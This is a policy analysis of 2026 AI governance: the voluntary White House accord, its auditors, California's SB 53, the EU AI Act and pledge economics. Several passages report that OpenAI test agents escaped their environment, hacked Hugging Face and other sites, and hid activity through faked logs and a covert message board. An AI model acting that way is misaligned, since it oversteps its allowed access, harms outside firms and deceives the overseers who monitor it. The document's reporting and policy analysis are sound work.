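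LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer system without permission. It also relies on a state law, in force since 1 January 2026, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST seeks an injunction to prevent further unauthorised access, but no damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

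Two parts of the case look difficult. The first is the word "knowingly". The 2026 law removes one defence, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI itself, not just its software, had the necessary knowledge. The dates may help LASST, because OpenAI restarted the tests two days after shutting down a system that its agents had compromised. But OpenAI could have known that agents had escaped once without knowing that they were entering Hugging Face.

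The second is LASST's right to sue. Duball calls the case a class action, which would mean LASST represented a group of victims, but Bot Mutiny describes a suit over LASST's own injury. The nonprofit says its staff "diverted dozens of hours of work" to brief regulators and the public about the breach. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer over staff time spent responding to one of Aetna's policies. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told *WIRED* that the nonprofit sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not acting, for what he called "structural reasons".

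If LASST wins, the court will forbid OpenAI to do roughly what the accord's hacking clause says its models should not do, and OpenAI could be penalized for contempt if it disobeys. LASST can seek this order without mentioning the accord. However, plaintiffs like LASST need an injury and a law that covers it. A company that hired no auditor, wrote no internal standards and had no incident would have broken most of the accord without giving anyone a reason to sue over harm.

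The complaint also relies heavily on two reports published on 26 August, one by OpenAI and one by METR. Without them, LASST could hardly have described what happened inside OpenAI's test environment. A company that published less would be harder to sue, which is a reason to make incident reports compulsory.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The task force that oversees the accord has more ties to the companies than legal power over them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice-chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Stan reports that Clayton also runs the task force's working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

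The task force has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. At its first meeting, it commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civil and military uses, and "model control and accountability". Most of its agenda is therefore about future policy, and checking on six companies is only one of its jobs.

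The task force does fairly well on the first of the three measures, because the companies have agreed to answer to it and came when it called them in December. Its information is weaker. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that communication will now run through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own group, instead of a separate channel for each company. Officials will no longer have to hold six sets of talks, but joint answers may make it easier for a company to hide that it is behind schedule. The areas that the new controls are supposed to monitor are also undefined, so the task force may have trouble judging whether a company has covered them.

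The administration has announced no penalty for a missed deadline. It has other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June, but shutting down a product because a board committee met a week late would be disproportionate. Smaller penalties would be more credible. For example, the White House could publish a list of companies that missed a deadline, which would need no new law.

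Ferguson's two roles could link the pledge to an agency that can enforce one. Ferguson will learn what the companies say they have done as a member of the task force, and can demand the documents as chair of the FTC. But Ferguson also helps run a programme that the president presents as a success, and a case against a signatory would reflect badly on the programme. Nobody has shown that this has influenced the investigation, which began before the accord.

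The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, twelve days after the last published deadline. If the task force disbands then, it will probably be before any auditor has finished. The White House has not named a successor to the task force.

### The auditors due by 31 December

Each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Auditors will have a reason to be lenient, because a company that dislikes the findings can hire someone else the next year.

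An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, tested the effect of making auditors more independent of the companies they audit. The state required industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had someone recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot isolate the effect of who pays. Judging whether an AI company's controls work is also much harder than measuring pollution, but if anything that should make a lenient auditor harder to catch.

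American law dealt with a similar problem after the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Since 2002, a listed company's independent directors, rather than its managers, have had to appoint its financial auditor, and a separate oversight board inspects the audit firms. The accord also has a committee of independent directors, but does not let it choose the auditor. The December timetable also schedules the hiring a month before the committee meets, so managers may well have chosen the auditor before the directors discuss compliance.

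Nobody inspects AI auditors in this way. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit them and sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if companies had to buy it, but the gap is real. The accord sets no qualifications for auditors, so a company could hire almost anyone. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, writes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A strict rule on qualifications might therefore leave very few eligible firms.

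The published terms do not specify what the auditors will see. Under the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post, they will "monitor model safety", and under the accord they will assess controls, monitoring and detection. Neither document provides for access to unreleased models, records of past incidents or the staff who run the tests, so each contract will settle these points privately. An auditor of OpenAI who saw only written policies in June would have had no reason to notice the message board inside Artifactory.

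There is also no deadline for finishing an audit. Financial auditors work to a timetable because the law requires accounts every year, but no law sets a reporting period for the accord. The auditors will also arrive before there is much to audit, because the companies' minimum internal standards are not due until a month later and, as Faisal notes, the safeguards have no deadline for being fully in place. A sensible contract might call for a review of the plans first and tests of the controls later. The task force could still have required a first report by, say, the middle of 2027.

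*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC's investigation extends to METR, a nonprofit that has examined several companies' models. Curi expects the agency to send demands to third-party AI organisations after it sends them to the developers. This could help accountability, since the agency may be able to obtain what an evaluator saw under a confidentiality agreement, but it could also lead companies to show evaluators less.

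Trump offered another kind of check, saying the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Elon Musk had made a similar proposal in July, calling for leading developers to review one another's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). He suggested that they at least hold a call every few weeks about safety problems.

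Rivals have the technical skill that outside auditors may lack, and a commercial reason to find fault. But companies that review each other would also have a reason to be lenient, and reviewers would see their rivals' trade secrets. The accord provides for regular meetings on standards but does not let signatories inspect each other's models, so there is no mechanism yet for the policing Trump described.

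The companies respond to such complaints by calling the accord a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters after the lunch that "this is a start." That was a reasonable claim on the day of the signing, and the December dates partly support it. However, the signatories have not said what the next step would be, or whether it would include an auditor they do not choose.

### Congress, secrecy and the people outside the room

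Congress can question companies whether or not they have signed a pledge. Its committees can subpoena documents and executives, and lying to them is a crime, so a company's answer to a committee has more legal weight than its signature on the accord. In early December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, one of the signatories, about chips reaching China, and a senator later called for a referral to the Justice Department. A committee could likewise ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and what the auditor may see. Whether it does will depend on politics at the time, and a committee cannot use a hearing to order a company to change anything.

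The public has fewer rights. On 9 September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies wrote to Trump to ask for the release of the August testing framework. In the letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they argued that the framework "must be public" and that officials should develop it openly. The public can at least compare a company's conduct with the text of the accord, which it cannot do with the framework.

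The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 probably does not open the task force's meetings to the public. The act requires committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, generally hold them in public, keep minutes and have a balanced membership, but it exempts committees made up entirely of federal officials. All the task force's known leaders are officials, and attending its meetings probably does not make the companies members. In a 2005 case about Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, which had consulted industry, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto.

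The Frontier Model Forum would probably escape the act as well. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that advised the Justice Department on possible judges, because the government had neither set up nor controlled the committee. The science advisers' council includes people from outside government and has traditionally operated under the act, so the public is more likely to see its report on AI risk than the discussions that lead the task force to accept or reject it. Journalists can also request documents from the agencies involved under the Freedom of Information Act, but its exemptions for classified material and commercial secrets would cover much of what matters here.

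Some of the people with the most at stake have no role in the accord. Its layers involve a company, its auditor and its directors, but not the firms whose systems the agents entered, which were the first to suffer from the failures the accord is meant to prevent. Foreign governments also have no role, although Bot Mutiny has reported that one of OpenAI's agents got into an Australian Medicare portal. The victim of a future intrusion could learn of it from the company, or notice it, but could not hold the company accountable under the accord.

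Defenders of the accord can still argue that a signed public text makes bad conduct riskier for the companies that sign. House Speaker Mike Johnson called the accord a statement of commitments that "sets forth expectations", and Trump said that if something went wrong, "their companies are at stake". The argument has some merit. A chief executive who has signed a promise to control hacking by AI cannot later say that nobody had thought of the danger. In a negligence case, a plaintiff could point to the text as evidence of what careful developers regard as reasonable, although a court would not have to agree. Employees who object to a shortcut can cite the text to their managers.

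These effects depend on outsiders being able to see a breach, and the 31 December deadline will be an early test. A company that has hired an auditor but keeps the name secret will have met the deadline, but a reporter who asks for the name won't be able to distinguish it from a company that has hired nobody and declines to comment.

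## The record of binding rules

A company may not answer a reporter who asks it to name its auditor, but a state attorney general can send it a subpoena, as California's did to OpenAI in September 2026. Laws that bind frontier developers are now in force in California, the EU and South Korea, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Officials have used these and older laws to demand documents and threaten recalls. But as of early December, no authority had announced a penalty against a company for breaking the provisions written for frontier models.

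### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) to train a model. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Under California's *SB 53*, a large developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must explain how the company judges whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages the dangers of using a model internally. A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change,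 it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company decides how strict the framework is. An analysis by the California Assembly (2025) noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. The law's other main duties are these:

- A company that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on it. Large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part.
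- Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
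- Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt.

Only the attorney general can sue over these duties. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

The law also bars companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Late amendments narrowed the group of protected employees, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The special protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who came across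 a dangerous shortcut would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of suspected lawbreaking.

### An allegation within six weeks

The Midas Project made the first public allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. The watchdog alleged that OpenAI broke state law, as well as its own policy, by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its Preparedness Framework appeared to require (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

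OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It blamed the framework's ambiguous wording and said its internal safety advisers had confirmed that the model showed no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before releasing the model. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later it had not announced a case over the model.

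Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company chooses its own plan and may change it, but must not violate the plan or lie about it. The exemption for good-faith statements might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but it does not cover the separate duty to comply.

Johnston raised a second possible breach in July, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported Johnston's view that on a plain reading the models had reached "Critical", the highest danger level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about this. Within a month, according to Fortune, the company said its upcoming model Astra had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. Safety frameworks are meant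 to produce this kind of pause, but OpenAI was by then under heavy public scrutiny, so the pause is weak evidence that the law changed its behaviour.

### The hack that fell outside the law

Incident reporting under SB 53 was meant to alert the state to dangers that companies might prefer to keep quiet. But OpenAI had no clear duty to report the Hugging Face hack, the best-known AI incident of 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

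Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical incident, and three of them require actual harm, from bodily injury to mass death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and it has several conditions:

1. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring.
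2. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
3. Its conduct must demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Arnold and Llerena judged that the hack arguably met the second condition, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed environment and had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the third condition was the hardest to meet, because the hack hurt nobody physically and did little financial damage.

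The evidence for the first condition looks stronger now. METR's investigation, published 16 days after the hearing, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, as well as using their covert message board. Snow did not have that report when he spoke. But the Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover all security breaches at AI companies, so new evidence of deception might not have changed its position.

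Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that officials need the details of an incident to tell whether it meets these conditions, but can get those details only if the company reports it. Even a report the law requires need contain little more than a date and a brief summary.

OpenAI published its account of the hack on 21 July, well within the 15 days that SB 53 would have allowed. Hugging Face, the victim, had already disclosed the breach, but victims will not always disclose first. In September, Reuters connected OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover either incident.

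OpenAI also decided how much outside investigators could see. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, agreed to examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. SB 1047, the bill Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits, though auditors might still have disagreed with OpenAI about access to a particular incident.

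### The attorney general turns to older law

In February, California Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). After the Hugging Face hack, 15 states jointly demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, within two days of the White House lunch. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. Duball observed in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that official inquiries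 were increasing just as companies began work on the accord.

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, in a case that *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) calls sweeping. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The complaint calls the hack "entirely foreseeable" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and redacted messages, and of withholding the full list of incidents it knew about.

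Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) mentions two themes, deceptive safety claims and public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community, and local governments have used it to sue makers of lead paint and opioids. Neither theme depends on SB 53, so California's most important case against a frontier developer seems to rest mainly on law that predates frontier models.

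The suit nevertheless shows an advantage of binding rules over pledges. The state could take its dispute over OpenAI's allegedly limited answers to Bonta to a judge, whereas METR could only accept OpenAI's limits on what it could examine or decline the work. The court has not ruled on any of the allegations.

### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU has wider powers under its AI Act, which requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act classes the most capable models as posing systemic risk, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is one of them. Providers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The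 computing threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue.

These duties are general, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice that spells out ways to meet them. The Commission published it in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety chapter, a company must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. It must also have outside evaluators test each of these models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator.

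OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must therefore show in another way that it meets its duties under the Act.

The Code's disclosure rules may also explain why Mistral signed it but never published the framework it promised at Seoul. The Code mainly requires companies to give documents to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary or nothing, so officials in Brussels could know more about Mistral's safety practices than any outside watchdog does.

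#### What the Commission has done

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and restrict access to a model, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

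The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post by TIC's en la Web. Some requests concerned the safety of advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data.

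On 11 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, disclosed information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacks. The AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relied on Euronews.

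Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It exempts research and testing on a model before it goes on the market, and one of the two models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, belonged to a family that American officials had cleared for a broad launch two days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The Act may therefore cover part of the incident, but OpenAI had switched off the public product's filters for the test. The Commission would not discuss which versions are available in the EU.

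By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall. Fines against large technology companies in Europe usually follow years of investigation, so four months is too short to show whether the Commission is willing to impose them.

#### What the EU postponed

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, now apply from 2 August 2028. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline was the previous August.

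The delay did not affect the duties on general-purpose models. The rules on marking AI-generated content also took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers of older systems were given four more months to comply. The 2023 White House commitments included a similar promise for sound and images, and the EU's rule also covers text. Anyone who breaks the rule risks the same maximum fine as a provider of a general-purpose model.

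### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York's RAISE Act will resemble California's SB 53 when it takes effect. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the developers. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

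All three states also copied the same definition of a critical incident. New York's reporting deadline is much shorter, but a hack like the one on Hugging Face may not trigger it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act does not require them to publish a framework. Other provisions cover the labelling of generated content and "high-impact" uses such as healthcare, and large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

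| Law | When it applies | Highest penalty | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation | No announced penalty |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since 2 August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Formal requests for information |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | Not yet possible |
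| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Since 22 January 2026 | 30 million won | Grace period on fines |

### One duty as a pledge and as a law

The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework and follow it. SB 53 imposes nearly the same duty, so the two can be compared directly.

| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must do it | Companies that signed, 20 so far, in North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf | Developers above the computing and revenue thresholds, whether or not they agree |
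| What the framework must contain | Thresholds of intolerable risk, and a promise to abandon a model that cannot stay below them | An explanation of how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk |
| What counts as a breach | Missing the deadline, or ignoring the framework. Nobody has authority to decide | Failing to publish or follow the framework, or misleading people about it. A court decides |
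| Can the company weaken it? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons | Yes, on the same condition, within 30 days |
| Who finds out | Watchdogs, journalists and leakers | The same people, and the attorney general through subpoenas |
| What follows | Criticism | Up to $1 million per violation, if the attorney general sues and wins |

The Seoul pledge is stricter than SB 53 in one important respect. Its signatories promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, while a company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a framework that never requires it to stop. But under SB 53, a judge can decide whether a company has followed its framework. When xAI exceeded its own limit on lying in August 2025, it replied that the limit did not cover coding models, and the matter ended there. Had this happened after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Attorney General Bonta could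 have demanded xAI's internal messages about what the limit meant and asked a court to decide.

#### Did frameworks improve?

The number of published frameworks was still 12 in early 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect. The law could do little to raise the number, because the companies most likely to meet both of its thresholds, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, had all published before Newsom signed it. The Seoul signatories that never published despite their pledge, such as Mistral and Inflection, are probably too small to be covered by SB 53.

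The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge, because nobody has graded the same ones by the same method before and after January 2026. The clearest change was for the worse. Eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, and nothing in the law prevented it. The company also kept its detailed policy out of the thinner document it wrote for the statute. This was a sensible response to a law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules, because a company that puts fewer rules in the legal document has fewer to break.

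SB 53 has partly closed this loophole by banning misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a company makes them. If Anthropic seriously misrepresented a danger in one of its voluntary Risk Reports, the attorney general could sue. The law has also added information that the public cannot see, such as the summaries on internal use. The public may get its first view of this information in 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised annual reports on the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may contain little if the definition of an incident stays so narrow.

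### Objections and replies

#### Legislators are slow to repair a law

Those who followed the August hearing knew that SB 53 had missed the Hugging Face hack. Two weeks later, OpenAI, which had opposed the bill, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Four months after the hearing, the law's definition of an incident is unchanged. By contrast, less than three weeks after companies signed the accord, the Super Intelligence Force asked them to report rogue behaviour.

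A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*) and signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards in November.

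According to the text reproduced by CounselStack, a legal database, SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept federal reporting rules, including guidance documents, in place of its own if they are at least about as strict. A company that chose to follow the federal rules and then ignored them would violate state law. The Super Intelligence Force's October instruction is far too vague for this now, but if the force put it into precise written guidance, California could make it enforceable for any company that chose the federal rules.

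Arnold and Llerena want legislators to give agencies limited power to adjust the reporting rules, with quick notice of the most serious events and periodic reports on the rest. That would reduce the delay, though companies could fairly complain if an agency kept changing what they had to report.

#### Companies shape the law

SB 53 is weaker than the bill it replaced. It does not require audits or a "kill switch" for shutting a model down. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. OpenAI later asked for tougher rules, but that does not settle the concern about industry influence, since a large company can bear compliance costs that would hurt a smaller rival.

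The community of experts is also small. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53 written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Since finishing work on it, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives SB 53's reports, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but companies and regulators are hiring from the same pool of experts.

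This problem is worse with pledges, because the companies write them. Zuckerberg drafted the September accord, whereas industry groups that disliked SB 53 had to oppose it in public. An Assembly committee's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents and Anthropic as a supporter (California Assembly). The groups that fought the weakened bill evidently did not see it as a favour. The law's thresholds also exempt small companies from most of the compliance work, which limits how far it can be used against them.

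#### Companies can comply on paper

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A company can publish a vague framework, follow it easily and satisfy the law without becoming any safer.

Defenders of the law reply that it is supposed to produce evidence first. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments that act too early may lock in bad rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed. They say SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives officials ways to verify what the companies disclose. That plan is reasonable only if someone verifies the disclosures. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and fuller incident reports, and that it must prepare for AI that automates AI research. SB 813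 may supply some of that capacity, but a framework for assessments will help little if no company has to undergo one.

#### Enforcement is thin

The EU's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). 高 reported that Brando Benifei, one of the Act's chief negotiators in the European Parliament, publicly complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company's blog post. California's maximum penalty per violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The EU could impose a $300 million fine on a company with $10 billion in revenue, while California would have to prove 300 separate violations to reach the same sum.

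A small unit can still be effective if it chooses a few important cases, and the legal duty to answer its letters doesn't depend on its size. In California, the investigation before a penalty matters more than the size of the penalty, because a company may fear the release of its internal messages more than a $1 million fine. This argument would be stronger if the attorney general had brought a case under SB 53. So far, a developer deciding whether to follow an inconvenient clause in its framework has seen two public allegations against OpenAI and no announced penalty for either.

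## Why companies keep or break pledges, and whether pledges delay law

No regulator can fine a company simply for breaking a pledge, but companies still keep many of them. Most of the original Seoul signatories published a safety framework, and the leading developers showed evidence of doing most of what they had promised the White House in 2023. Companies have also dropped promises, most notably Anthropic's promise to pause.

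Economists who study voluntary programmes in older industries argue that a company keeps a pledge when breaking it would probably hurt the company more than keeping it, for example by causing a scandal that leads to a law. This creates a problem for governments, because a pledge that makes a law less likely also weakens one reason for keeping the pledge.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that keeping a pledge costs a company *c*. If the company breaks the pledge, outsiders find out with probability *p*, and the company then suffers a loss *L*. Keeping the pledge pays when

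c < p × L

The loss has two parts. The company loses customers, staff or official goodwill, worth *r*. Official goodwill can matter a great deal to companies that need data centres. On the day of the 2026 accord, Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres despite local objections, as The Straits Times reported, and these companies would not want to lose that support. The breach also raises the probability of a strict law by *q*, and the law would cost the company *d*. The loss is therefore L = r + (q × d).

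The figures in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Companies that signed the pledge | 6, all the same size |
| Yearly cost of keeping it (c) | $40 million each |
| Chance that outsiders detect a breach (p) | 30% |
| Lost business and goodwill after detection (r) | $50 million |
| Rise in the chance of a strict law (q) | 10 percentage points |
| Cost of that law to each company (d) | $600 million |

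A company that breaks the pledge expects to lose 0.3 × ($50 million + 0.1 × $600 million), or $33 million. Keeping the pledge costs $40 million, so the company breaks it.

A strict law would cost the other five companies $3 billion between them, so the breach costs them an expected 0.3 × 0.1 × $3 billion, or $90 million. The company that broke the pledge ignores this cost because it falls on its rivals. If all six companies break the pledge for the same reason, each saves $40 million but expects to lose about $123 million, with $33 million coming from its own breach and $90 million from the other five. Each would have been $83 million better off if all six had kept the pledge. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, identifies this kind of free-riding as a basic problem of self-regulation, because the whole industry often bears the costs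 when self-regulation fails.

A small rise in the chance of detection can reverse the decision. If it goes from 30% to 40%, the expected loss from a breach becomes $44 million, and the company keeps the pledge. If it stays at 30% and nobody expects a law, the expected loss falls to $15 million, and outsiders would have to detect 80% of breaches to make the pledge worth keeping.

A company can also avoid the problem by promising something it already does, so that *c* is close to zero. It will then keep its pledge without changing its behavior. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton, 2007) gives a German example. German industry pledged to cut its energy consumption by 20% by 2005, or about 1.3% a year, although it had cut emissions by 2.3% a year between 1970 and 1993.

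The model leaves out moral conviction, which would lead some executives to keep a safeguard at a loss and some of their staff to resign if the company dropped it. It also assumes that every company dislikes regulation, but a large developer that can absorb the costs more easily than its rivals has less reason to worry about provoking a law.

### How the threat of a law produces restraint

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies might prevent a law through voluntary restraint. In the model, consumers who want a law have to pay for political action, such as organising and lobbying. If companies restrain themselves enough, a law is no longer worth that cost, and consumers don't push for it.

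Another invented example shows why this might be good for the public. Suppose a strict law would bring people benefits worth $30 million and campaigning for it would cost them $10 million, for a net gain of $20 million. If companies voluntarily provide benefits worth $21 million, the law would add only $9 million, less than the cost of the campaign. People therefore don't campaign, and they are $1 million better off than if they had campaigned and won.

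The result depends on people being able to judge what the companies have done. If the restraint appears to be worth $21 million but is really worth $5 million, people still do not push for a law, and they end up $15 million worse off than if they had won one. The result also depends on companies being unable to withdraw the restraint once public attention has moved on. Both conditions are doubtful for AI pledges, since outsiders can check only some of them and companies can revise their frameworks.

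Maxwell and colleagues also found that companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals when the threat of regulation grew, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

### Evidence from older programmes

#### Responsible Care

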